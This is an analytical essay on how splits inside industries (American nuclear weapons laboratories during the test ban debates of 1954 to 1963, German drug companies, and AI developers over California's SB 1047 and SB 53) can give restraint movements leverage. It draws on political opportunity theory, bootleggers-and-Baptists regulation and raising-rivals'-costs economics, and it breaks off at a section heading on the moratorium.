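# Divisions within the nuclear weapons and AI industries as openings for movements that seek restraint

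## How a split inside an industry can help those who want it restrained

A restraint movement is an organised campaign to stop, slow or limit the development or use of a technology. Its organisers usually come from outside the industry that builds the technology. They have few of the industry's experts and little of its money, and the officials they hope to persuade tend to ask the industry for advice. Some campaigns have nevertheless found allies inside it. Campaigners have often seen their best chance in an industry split, which is an open disagreement over a proposed limit among those who build, fund or staff a technology.

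The American nuclear weapons industry split over limits on testing during the Cold War, and AI companies have split over regulation in the 2020s. Each split gave outsiders leverage only if it enabled them to change what decision-makers would otherwise have done. This is hard to establish, because a government that adopts a limit campaigners wanted and some insiders endorsed might have adopted it anyway.

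### Two industries and four proposals

Two laboratories design American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, dates from 1943, and Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design centre. The University of California ran both throughout the Cold War. The federal government funds them and is the only possible buyer for their warhead designs. Private contractors build the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry the weapons.

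The AI industry is commercial. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the best-known American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) compete for customers, staff and computer chips. Their funding comes from venture funds, cloud-computing companies and other investors, which sometimes back their own competitors. Google, for example, sells its own models and holds a stake in Anthropic. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A rule that one of these companies could easily follow might therefore make it impossible for another to keep operating as it does.

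From the 1950s onward, the test ban campaign sought to end nuclear test explosions. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited them in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. A comprehensive test ban would have prohibited underground tests too. The nuclear freeze was a 1980s proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union together halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. SB 1047 was a California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

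### Where an industry can split

Companies normally want different things from government. Hart (2003) argued in *Business Is Not an Interest Group* that most political issues matter to only a few firms, or to a single one. In American lobbying reports from 1996, individual firms accounted for 56 per cent of reported spending. Airline lobbyists told one pair of researchers that they spent 75 to 95 per cent of their time on matters affecting only their own firm, or their firm and one other. Whether a disagreement between two companies helps a campaigner therefore depends on what it is about and who is involved.

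A split between organisations is the easiest kind to see, because each organisation has a position and somebody to state it. Los Alamos can give Congress different advice from Livermore, and one AI company can endorse a bill that another is lobbying to defeat. These positions carry the authority of the whole organisation, but they can change fast. Hart pointed out that companies drop issues and reverse positions more readily than citizen groups do, since business conditions shift more than the commitments of members. A citizen group that reversed itself would lose its members and their money, while a company's lobbyists carry out whatever the chief executive decides.

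That hierarchy makes a split inside one organisation very different. An engineer who disagrees with the executives has no vote on the company's position, and must persuade them, leave, or talk to outsiders. Milder splits exist higher up in companies. Wilson (2001), reviewing three books on business and politics, described Cathie Jo Martin's interviews with hundreds of corporate government-relations executives, many of whom favoured national health insurance and family leave. He raised the worry that such executives are simply more liberal than their superiors, who would overrule them when it mattered. Martin had considered and rejected that possibility, but it remains a fair worry about any company whose policy staff sound friendlier to regulation than its board.

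The people who pay for a technology can also disagree with the people who build it. The government pays for nuclear weapons and decides whether to accept limits on them, so when a president or a congressional majority turns against a weapons programme, the disagreement has already reached the people who decide. AI investors lack that authority, but they can withhold money, press a company's managers or lobby on their own account. They may also own parts of several companies with opposed interests.

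Those who finance an industry do not always divide it. *Power without Efficacy* (Mizruchi, 2007) describes the large American commercial banks of the postwar decades as a stabilizing force. Because they lent to every sector, they cared about the economy as a whole. They could settle disputes between industries and discipline capitalists who behaved erratically. An investor with stakes across the AI industry might play the same role.

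### From a split to a changed decision

A split inside an industry leads to restraint only if it causes some official to act differently. This could happen in at least four ways.

Officials judging a technical proposal depend on people who know the technology. If every qualified person gives the same answer, a legislator who votes the other way looks reckless. When experts with comparable credentials disagree in public, officials have more room to choose. The German movement against genetic engineering had this kind of help in the 1980s. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) describes the Ökoinstitut, a think tank founded in 1977 by scientists opposed to nuclear power. Courts and politicians often asked its staff for expert opinions, and the institute's reports gave the activists' case scientific credibility.

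But when experts disagree, an official can side with either group. One who already opposes a limit will pick an expert who agrees, as senators on both sides of the 1963 treaty could do. Others may wait for the experts to settle the matter, and a movement that wants a new restriction won't get it while they wait.

A split can also help more modestly, by giving legislators political cover. A legislator may favour a limit but fear being accused of weakening national defence or driving an industry out of the state. That accusation is harder to make when a laboratory director or a large company has endorsed the limit. The endorser must have an obvious stake in the industry, and the endorsement wins votes only from legislators who were already close to voting yes.

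It also helps little when opponents have political cover of their own, as they often do. American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* summarised a study by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues of nearly a hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues. The study found that coalitions of businesses and nonprofit groups were common, often on both sides of the same issue, and that money had almost no relationship to policy change.

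A campaign may fail even without organised opponents. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) recounts an attempt to repeal the American telephone tax, which dated from the Spanish-American War. The repeal had well-connected backers, public support and no organised opponents. The House passed it in May 2000 with only two members voting against, but the Senate then postponed it.

A split can give outsiders access to inside information. An employee who disagrees with the official line may know of test results, accidents or internal forecasts that contradict it. A campaigner who has this information can ask a legislator about something specific, which is much more useful than giving a general warning. But the information is hard to get. Secrecy laws with criminal penalties bind weapons scientists, and an AI employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement and be waiting for shares to vest. Even a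 document that alarms specialists may not persuade a committee to act, and then the disclosure leads only to a news story.

The last route is a bargain with the more willing party. Negotiators amend the proposal until one company or laboratory will support it, or at least stop fighting it, so the industry is no longer united in opposition. This requires a concession for consent, which is money, weaker terms or some other benefit that an opponent of a limit receives in return for dropping its opposition. If the concession is large enough, the movement wins a limit that does little to restrain the industry.

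The party willing to compromise may also be unable to persuade others to join it. Wilson noted that when an American umbrella group such as the Chamber of Commerce compromises, it risks losing members to competing groups that call the compromise a betrayal. Firms also learn from their defeats, so a bargain that was available from a disorganised industry may not be available a decade later. Wilson cited Sandra Suarez's study of drug companies that received tax breaks for manufacturing in Puerto Rico. The companies failed to mobilise fully in the 1970s and the breaks were restricted, but they defended them far more effectively in 1986 and 1993.

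### Political opportunity and divided elites

Political opportunity theory, which Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow did much to develop in sociology, starts from the observation that grievances are far more common than successful movements. Something other than the strength of the grievance must therefore explain success. In his 1982 book on the black civil rights movement in the United States, McAdam attributed much of the movement's success to changes in the surrounding politics. Tarrow named the changes he thought most important in *Power in Movement* (1994), including new access to institutions, unstable political alignments, influential allies and divisions among elites.

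On this account, divided elites help a movement in two ways. People are more willing to join when those in power look unsure of themselves, and an elite faction that is losing an argument has a reason to seek outside support, even from people it would ordinarily ignore. *Movements as Political Conditions for Diffusion* (Schneiberg 2013), a study of American cooperatives, also includes elite support among the factors that can decide whether mobilisation produces results.

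The trouble with the theory is that almost anything can count as an opportunity. Goodwin and Jasper complained in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* that scholars had stretched the concept to cover a wide variety of phenomena and causal mechanisms. The complaint applies with some force to divided elites, because every elite contains disagreements. A historian will find them behind failed campaigns as well as successful ones. The theory is useful only when the historian can name a person or body whose decision changed and explain how the division changed it.

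It is also mainly a theory about movements and governments. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, sought a similar theory for industries. She studied the movement against genetically modified crops in Western Europe, which had severely disrupted a major industry, and thought scholars had neglected the features of targets other than the state. An industry has economic, organisational and cultural features that make it easier or harder for a movement to change what companies do. She called the resulting openings and obstacles "industry opportunity structures".

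By this standard the weapons laboratories were a poor target, because they had no consumers for campaigners to alarm and no sales to lose. An AI company has paying customers who can switch to a competitor and staff who can leave for one. But AI companies are not necessarily easier to restrain, because the competition that makes a company careful of its reputation also puts it at a disadvantage if it slows down alone.

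### Six German drug companies

The most detailed evidence on how protest affects companies internally comes from the German pharmaceutical industry. German firms were among the first to explore genetic engineering, but by the early 1990s several of the largest had fallen behind, and a $37 million Hoechst plant in Frankfurt stood idle. To find out why, Weber and colleagues studied Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim over the period from 1980 to 1990. These six companies made up about 80 per cent of the research-intensive part of the industry. The researchers collected 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage and company documents, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. They stopped at 1990 because a federal law on biotechnology plants took effect the next year, and they wanted to observe the movement's effect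 on companies separately from the law's.

Several of the companies the movement targeted cut back their German biotechnology or moved it abroad, even though the movement failed by the usual measures. It started no consumer boycott and won no say on any company's board, and the eventual law permitted many of the practices that activists fundamentally opposed. Executives and company scientists rejected its arguments in public and in private, and labour leaders thought it threatened jobs.

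The companies' internal politics explain this. A new technology needs managers who will use their own influence to support it, and public hostility made that risky. Executives who promoted biotechnology could look besieged to their peers. Some scientists who had worked on it in an American laboratory did not want to continue after they came home. A former head of research recalled colleagues who hid their work from their own children, because the children's teachers would criticise it.

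Other insiders had their own reasons for wanting biotechnology to do badly. Researchers trained in organic chemistry stood to lose status to molecular biologists. Heads of chemical divisions competed with the pharmaceutical division for money and promotion. The protests gave both groups respectable arguments that they could use without believing them.

Protest also made German projects less attractive financially. Activists filed objections and lawsuits, and after the Green Party joined Hesse's state government in 1985, its environment minister blocked Hoechst's permits until a later government restored them. Boehringer Mannheim got approval for a plant expansion in Bavaria in a few months, while Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt. One executive told the interviewers that, as a rule of thumb, a company that overspends by half on developing a drug loses 10 per cent of the total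 return, while a company that launches a year late loses 30 per cent. On those figures, even an executive who didn't care about the activists' views would have rated a German project lower.

The companies responded differently. Bayer, Hoechst and BASF also made chemicals, and their managers compared a biotechnology plant with investments in very different businesses. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to put future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in Berkeley the same year, and BASF put its main biotechnology research centre near Boston. The two Boehringer companies concentrated on medicines and saw biotechnology as unavoidable. They were also far from the centres of protest, and they continued their biotechnology work in Germany. Both launched biotechnology products in the 1990s. So did Schering, which had begun selling its chemical businesses and had bought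 two American biotechnology firms. The diversified companies were less successful.

Weber and colleagues trace the mechanism closely, but they studied too few companies to separate causes that occurred together. The diversified firms were also the more prominent targets, and Hoechst's location in Frankfurt worked against it. Much of the work also moved abroad, which is little gain for a movement that objects to the technology itself and not just to its location.

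Still, the case shows that campaigners can affect divisions inside an industry without finding and helping sympathetic insiders. The German activists had almost no sympathisers in the companies, but their protests made existing and rather ordinary rivalries more important.

If companies were vulnerable because they were diversified, a weapons laboratory should be hard to influence in this way because it exists to design weapons, and so should a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google should be easier to influence because it has other businesses to invest in. That last inference is shaky, because Google's executives may well regard AI as essential to the rest of the company, much as the Boehringer managers regarded biotechnology.

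### Whether unity wins

Those who hope for an industry split assume that a united industry is powerful. The political scientist Robert Dahl, cited by Mizruchi, argued in 1958 that a group needs both resources and unity to have power. The American evidence fits this assumption poorly.

Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, examined lawmaking in the United States after the Second World War. He inferred what business wanted from the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for businesses of every kind. According to American Affairs, he covered well over two thousand issues on which the Chamber had taken a side. He picked out the issues that united business across industries and asked how far public opinion and elections explained what legislators did about them. Business tended to lose on these issues unless the public supported it. According to Wilson's summary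 of the book, business was more likely to win when it was less united.

The size of an issue explains both why business unites and why it loses, so this finding is less discouraging than it looks for anyone who hopes to benefit from a split. Smith's examples of issues that unite business are tax rates, air pollution and product liability. These are large, well-publicised issues on which labour unions and public interest groups also mobilise, and politicians who side with business on them have to answer to voters. Business does well on technical matters that concern only a few firms because it has no serious opponent there, and Smith himself worried about how much it gets.

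In this research, "less cohesive" often means that the other companies did not care, and mostly does not mean that companies were openly at odds. The research also measures cohesion across business as a whole, so business could count as less cohesive on an AI bill that AI companies unanimously opposed if every retailer and steelmaker ignored it. We therefore cannot tell from Smith's result whether outsiders gain when an industry divides over a limit. The result does offer a rival explanation for cases in which they seem to gain, which is that the public was paying attention and politicians would have acted against a united industry too.

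Wilson admired Smith's book but thought it relied too heavily on some of its statistics. Smith denied that politicians yield to business when the economy is weak, mainly because his model found no such pattern. But public opinion and pro-business policy are hard to measure, so his failure to find a pattern is not strong evidence that there is none.

Later work by Martin Gilens, which American Affairs reviews alongside this study, also conflicts with it. Gilens compared survey answers on 1,779 issues with policy four years later and found that the preferences of average citizens had little or no effect. Affluent citizens had the most influence, and business groups had considerably less. The choice of issues may explain part of the conflict, since the earlier study concentrates on issues that unite business, while Gilens used whatever pollsters had asked about. But pollsters mostly ask about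 matters in the news, so some conflict probably remains.

Mizruchi's work suggests that an industry's unity depends on its enemies. Large American corporations, he argues, were organised and fairly moderate in the postwar decades, when an active state, strong unions and the banks constrained them. In the 1970s and 1980s they beat back regulation and organised labour. The banks then declined, and the corporations stopped acting together and pursued their own separate concerns. This is a historical argument about one country, without a comparison case. If he is right, an industry splits when it feels safe, and a restraint movement that becomes a serious threat may end the division it had been using.

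### Companies that ask for rules

A company that breaks with its industry to support a limit may do so because the limit will hurt its competitors more than it hurts the company. If so, the company is using the movement and was not won over by its efforts.

The best-known version of the idea comes from Yandle, a regulator. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalled joining the federal government in 1976 to review proposed regulations, ready to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His title refers to laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they remove the legal competition for a day.

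Sixteen years later, Yandle restated the theory more exactly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Lasting social regulation happens when both groups demand it. The moral campaigners give politicians a public reason to act, those who expect to profit provide resources, and neither contribution is enough alone. He added that Baptists may care mostly about the principle of a rule, whereas bootleggers care about its details and would never, for example, support a ban on drinking on Sundays.

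His examples support this. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, whose western competitors mined the low-sulphur kind. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser, but they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million.

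*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can gain by raising its competitors' costs, including through product standards and other government regulations. A company that cuts prices to ruin its competitors loses money until they fail, whereas raising their costs makes them cut output at once and can benefit the company even if they stay in business.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. At price *p*, the dominant firm sells *x* = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*, *a*), which is total demand less the fringe's supply. The variable *a* measures how far the dominant firm goes in raising costs. The firm chooses *x* and *a* to maximise *px* − *C*(*x*, *a*), its revenue less its costs. A higher *a* shrinks the fringe's supply, so the dominant firm can sell its old quantity at a higher price. A sufficient condition for the strategy to be profitable is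 that this price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does.

For small changes, the model implies that the price rises by the increase in the fringe's marginal cost divided by 1 + *ε*/((1 − *σ*)*η*). *ε* measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, *η* measures how strongly the fringe expands its supply, and *σ* is the dominant firm's market share. With *ε* = 0.5, *η* = 1 and a share of 60 per cent, the divisor is 2.25. A rule that adds $9 to the fringe's cost per unit then lets the dominant firm charge $4 more, and the firm gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost.

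Many AI safety rules would not work this way. Writing a safety framework costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and a fixed cost like this gives a rival that stays in business no reason to produce less. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that an equal fixed cost on every firm can still benefit one of them if it drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. The firm gains if the extra profit from facing one fewer competitor exceeds its own compliance cost.

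In a hypothetical market with one large firm and one small one, a rule costs each firm $5 million a year.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the rule | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 10% |
| Profit after the rule, if both stay | $1.995 billion | loss of $1 million |

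The small firm closes, and its customers must go elsewhere. If half of its revenue, $25 million, moves to the large firm, which keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar as profit, the large firm earns an extra $7.5 million. After paying $5 million for compliance, it gains $2.5 million. It breaks even if a third of the small firm's revenue moves over and loses money if less does.

If the small firm instead starts with a profit of $8 million, it still makes $3 million after paying to comply. It keeps its customers, so the large firm gains nothing for the $5 million it spent. The large firm also gains no customers if the rule exempts small companies. SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers, which weakens their motive to support it as a way to drive out start-ups, but not as a way to drive out each other.

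Even in the favourable case, $2.5 million is trivial beside a profit of $2 billion and would hardly justify the lobbying. The suspicion is more plausible when the rule would deter a future competitor that might have become large. Other selfish motives don't depend on hurting a rival. Hart mentions American Express, which "built political capital" by taking up a popular issue that mattered little to its business.

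A company can help a movement even when its motive is selfish. In the example of the bootleggers and the Baptists, the Baptists did get the bars closed. But the movement has to watch the content of the rule, since a company that wants protection from competitors will press for terms that restrict entry and may not care whether the dangerous activity shrinks.

Motive does matter when somebody claims credit. In June 1998 the oil company Shell announced that it was leaving the Global Climate Coalition, a group opposed to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions. Friends of the Earth said that its hard work had paid off. Yandle paired this claim with a remark by a Shell chairman, Mark Moody-Stuart, that the company was promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves. Limits on carbon emissions would favor natural gas because it burns more cleanly than coal. The campaign may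 still have contributed, but the departure counts as leverage only if Shell would have stayed in the coalition had nobody campaigned, and its gas business is a reason to doubt that.

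## Scientists who contradicted each other over the test ban, 1954 to 1963

In the 1954 Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust from the explosion, called fallout, came down on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts the episode among the causes of a worldwide campaign against testing. President Dwight Eisenhower already had some interest in a halt. That May he told the National Security Council that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot, because everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the tests and funded the weapons laboratories, and the idea stalled.

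### Strauss, Teller and Lawrence

The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted testing to continue and played down the fallout. He also had a large say in which scientists the president heard. In October 1956, while the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson was campaigning for a test ban, Strauss sent Eisenhower a statement on testing and told him that a "distinguished and representative group" of American scientists endorsed it (Strauss, 1956, *Memorandum for the President*). The following August, Eisenhower had to decide on the next test series, among other matters. Strauss wrote that the president did not want to decide without hearing from him first and summoned him the same afternoon (Strauss, 1957, *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*).

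Strauss's influence was greatest in June 1957, when American negotiators in London were discussing a temporary halt to tests. On 24 June he and three physicists from the University of California met Eisenhower at the White House to talk about "clean" bombs. Ernest Lawrence had founded the university's Radiation Laboratory, of which Livermore was a branch. Edward Teller had done more than anyone to promote the hydrogen bomb, and Mark Mills worked on weapons at Livermore. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion, and most of its fallout comes from the fission, so a design that drew more of its energy from fusion would be cleaner. According to *Test Ban* (1957), the Federation of American Scientists' account for its members, the physicists said they could already cut fallout by 95 per cent and could make it negligible with further work. They strongly implied that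 this would take four or five more years of tests.

This argument turned the public's fear of fallout into a reason to keep testing. Eisenhower told reporters that week to expect an "absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. He said he would still try to negotiate a ban under strict conditions, though a ban might delay the work.

The claim had serious weaknesses, and people inside the laboratories knew them. The historian Gregg Herken collected the evidence in his notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Herbert York, the director of Livermore, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as an ordinary one. The two designs the laboratories were preparing to test weighed six tons and more than eight tons, far too heavy for the missiles then planned. Even a perfectly clean bomb would release neutrons that made the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive.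 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned the Commission that cleaner bombs would be less powerful, but Strauss ignored him.

Some of Bradbury's staff objected publicly. The Los Alamos chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, which had more than 50 members, sent a statement to Eisenhower and members of Congress in July 1957. Its members regretted that people could read the three physicists' views as an indirect attack on the American proposals in London. They wrote that the country had to choose between war and peace, and that an improvement in bombs was insignificant next to that choice. These weapons laboratory employees were contradicting the best-known weapons scientists in the country, but they had no way to meet with the president.

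### A second group of advisers

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, Eisenhower began to consult more scientists. One was I. I. Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who sat on a scientific advisory committee that had previously had little influence. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) describes their meeting on 29 October, which Strauss also attended. Rabi's committee believed that the Soviet warhead had a flaw that further tests would reveal to its designers, so he wanted Eisenhower to consider ending tests at once. If both countries went on testing, he argued, American weapons would improve but the Soviets would catch up.

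Then he told the president, in front of Strauss, that it had been a great mistake to accept the views of Teller and Lawrence. Eisenhower replied that he had met the two men because a congressional committee asked him to, and that he thought they were eminent in their field. He asked whether the various groups of scientists respected each other. He plainly could not judge between them himself, and he told the meeting to bring the scientists together to settle the question.

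The dispute was never settled, but Eisenhower now had a permanent alternative to Strauss's advice. He upgraded Rabi's committee to the President's Science Advisory Committee and brought James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, into the White House as his science adviser. In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of testing. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists three questions: what the United States would lose by stopping, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could monitor a halt.

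Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, chaired the panel that answered them. Harold Brown represented Livermore, Carson Mark and Roderick Spence represented Los Alamos, and the other members came from the Air Force, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Atomic Energy Commission. The panel's conclusions, in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, were more guarded than either side's public statements. The panel thought a practical network could detect and identify Soviet tests, except for some small underground ones. It expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every class of warhead by the end of 1958, but expected unlimited testing to bring the two countries level eventually. Its members could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military gain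 or loss.

The Science Advisory Committee went further in April. It judged that the United States would keep its technical lead for a few years if testing stopped after that summer's series, and lose it otherwise. When Secretary of State John Foster Dulles met his disarmament advisers on 26 April, Strauss, Killian and a senior Pentagon official came to give their views, according to a State Department (1958) memorandum. By then the dispute was public. Time magazine reported that Teller and Strauss had argued against a test suspension before a Senate subcommittee, while Bethe and another physicist, Jay Orear, had argued for one.

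Policy changed quickly. In March 1958 Dulles suggested that Eisenhower announce a testing halt of about two years, to begin after the coming tests. Strauss and the Pentagon's leaders were at the meeting, whose record the State Department published as *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, and the proposal went no further. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Bethe's panel had reported between the meeting and the offer, but Nikita Khrushchev had also put Washington under great pressure by announcing on 31 March that the Soviet Union was stopping on its own. The new advisers gave Eisenhower technical grounds for a decision that he also had strong diplomatic reasons to make, and the documents do not show which mattered more.

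### How to tell a test from an earthquake

A large explosion in the air produces sound waves, a radio signal and debris that can be detected from a great distance. Underground tests were harder to detect, because a deep one may release no debris and the only sign of it far away is a tremor.

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to reach a seismograph on any side is a compression. In an earthquake, two masses of rock usually slip past each other, squeezing the rock in some directions and stretching it in others. If one reliable station clearly records a stretch first, the tremor was an earthquake. Seismologists call the direction of this first movement the sign of first motion, and in 1958 the Western scientists regarded it as the only proven way to tell explosions from earthquakes.

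The method can rule out a test but cannot prove one, because a tremor that reaches every station as a compression might still be an earthquake whose stretching waves missed the stations. The first movement is also slight, and background noise hides it when the tremor is weak. A cheating country could also swap a few wires in its own seismographs to make a compression look like a stretch, which is why the Western scientists would not rely on stations staffed only by locals.

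Bethe's panel estimated that the Soviet Union and China had some 2,500 tremors a year above a certain size, which censors have deleted from the published text. About 45 well-placed seismic stations could identify 88 per cent of them as earthquakes, leaving about 300 a year that could have been nuclear tests. Above a larger size, also deleted, only about 35 a year would remain unidentified. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have to travel to the area, find the exact spot and drill for radioactive samples. The panel wanted about 70 stations of all types inside the two countries, as well as mobile inspection teams and the right to fly over certain areas.

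The CIA's member thought this was more than the United States needed. He argued that a much smaller network would miss some tests but would still deter a government planning a whole series, because the risk of exposure would be high. For the next five years the scientists argued, often without saying so, over whether to judge a network by its ability to catch a single small test or by its ability to deter a sensible government from trying one.

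### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to put the monitoring question to scientists from East and West, who met in Geneva from the beginning of July until 21 August 1958. Jacobson and Stein (1966), who interviewed many of the participants, describe the meeting in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* as a cross between a diplomatic negotiation and a scientific congress. Neither delegation would reveal how well its own country's detection system worked. The leading Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, announced that his country had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer. The Americans had attempted 32, but only 30 had gone off, so they concluded that he had got the number from another source, perhaps intercepted radio traffic.

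The scientists considered three networks of monitoring stations, which they called control posts. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

| Network | Control posts worldwide | Performance on underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, would identify 5% of tests at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
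| Calculation by Harold Brown and Richard Latter | about 650 | Would identify 90% of tests at 1 kiloton |
| Agreed network | about 170 on land, and several ships | Would recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test, but only a small percentage of those as strong as a 1-kiloton test |

Brown was 29, and Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with military clients, was 35. Their figure of 650 was clearly unacceptable to the Soviet delegation, and a British scientist, William Penney, proposed the compromise. James Fisk, the head of the Western delegation, tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered the compromise an acceptable risk. He got no assurance, but he and his colleagues agreed to it anyway. Jacobson and Stein believe that many of them had not realised at the outset that their figures would become the basis for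 a treaty negotiation.

The experts concluded that the network could rule out 90 per cent of earthquakes as possible tests. The other tenth would still look suspicious, and the experts left the diplomats to decide which of those to inspect. Burr and Montford make the result sound better than it was when they summarise it as an ability to detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

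Lawrence was one of the American delegates, and he surprised Bethe by working wholeheartedly for an agreement. He fell ill and died that August, so Teller lost his most prestigious ally just as the two governments prepared to stop testing.

### New data and the "big hole"

The experts had a good theory of how seismic waves travel, but very little evidence of how strong a wave a given bomb would produce. They had to extrapolate from one test, Rainier, which the Americans had conducted under the Nevada desert in 1957. Bethe's panel had already warned that other tests might shake the ground less than Rainier.

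All three nuclear powers rushed to complete tests before their negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. The American tests included several underground, among them a 5-kiloton shot called Logan, and these produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed. That made a ban harder to monitor, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, and a monitor would have to distinguish a 5-kiloton test from many more of them. By the panel's figures, the number of doubtful tremors rose from about 35 a year at the larger size to about 300 at the smaller.

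Teller, who had become director of Livermore that year, went to see Strauss in December. According to Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Teller said the new results showed that tests as large as 20 kilotons could escape detection. He had sent a memorandum to the American delegation in Geneva, but the delegation ignored it. He complained that Rabi, Bethe and Robert Bacher, the physicists behind the test suspension, had also opposed the hydrogen bomb and had been wrong every time. Strauss, who had by then left the Commission, suggested a letter to the president. Teller expected the White House staff to pass it to Killian, so that Eisenhower would see a brief, disparaging version or nothing. Eighteen months earlier, Teller had argued his case to Eisenhower in person, with Strauss's help.

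The new data were misleading, as Burr and Montford note, but it took three years to find this out. In December 1961 the Americans tested a 5-kiloton bomb, Gnome, in a bed of salt in New Mexico. They expected a signal two and a half times weaker than that of an equal explosion in tuff, the soft volcanic rock used for their earlier underground shots. Instead the signal was several times stronger than Logan's, and stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan picked it up. Supporters of a ban were delighted. Less publicly, the test also showed that seismic waves travelled through the earth's crust at uneven speeds. When American scientists calculated Gnome's position from the signals alone, the true site fell outside the area that their own draft treaty would have let inspectors search. They also calculated a depth of 80 miles, when the bomb had been 1,200 feet down, and would have taken the explosion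 for an earthquake if they had not known about the test.

Albert Latter, a RAND physicist and Livermore consultant who had written a book with Teller in 1958, raised a second objection. At Geneva, Bethe had presented a paper arguing that nobody could muffle an underground explosion enough to hide it. Latter then worked out how to do it, using a method that physicists called decoupling and newspapers called the big hole. When a bomb is packed tightly in rock, the blast crushes the surrounding rock and drives a strong wave outwards. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a huge cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses much more gently on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the outgoing wave is far weaker.

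The pressure on the walls depends on the bomb's energy divided by the cavity's volume, so a bomb with ten times the energy needs a cavity ten times as large. If a cavity weakened the signal a hundredfold, a 20-kiloton test, larger than the Hiroshima bomb, would look like one of a fifth of a kiloton, far below anything the Geneva network could identify. Even a much better network would then be useless against a determined cheat.

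Digging the hole, however, would be difficult. The Atomic Energy Commission planned a cavity that would cost $3.2 million and take almost a year to make, for a trial explosion of only 0.1 kilotons. By the scaling rule, hiding 5 kilotons at the same depth would require fifty times the volume, and the diggers would have to dispose of the salt unnoticed. Nobody had tried it, and as late as September 1965 the United States had still not tested the theory with a nuclear explosion. The physics was sound, though. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* shows that the National Academy of Sciences still allowed for decoupled explosions when it assessed test-ban monitoring four decades later.

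Bethe accepted that decoupling would work but still favoured a ban. In a 1960 magazine article he asked whether the Russians would really negotiate a treaty just to violate it the next day. He had negotiated with their scientists and thought them sincere. Teller held that a treaty nobody could police would leave American security dependent on Russian truthfulness. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962), by a historian at the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, observed that the two men now differed over politics and not physics. The historian was hardly neutral, and he emphasised that the Soviets broke the moratorium a year after Bethe's article. But he was right that the disagreement was now political, and this made the scientists less useful to a president who had hoped they would settle the matter for him.

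### The moratorium and the missing inspections

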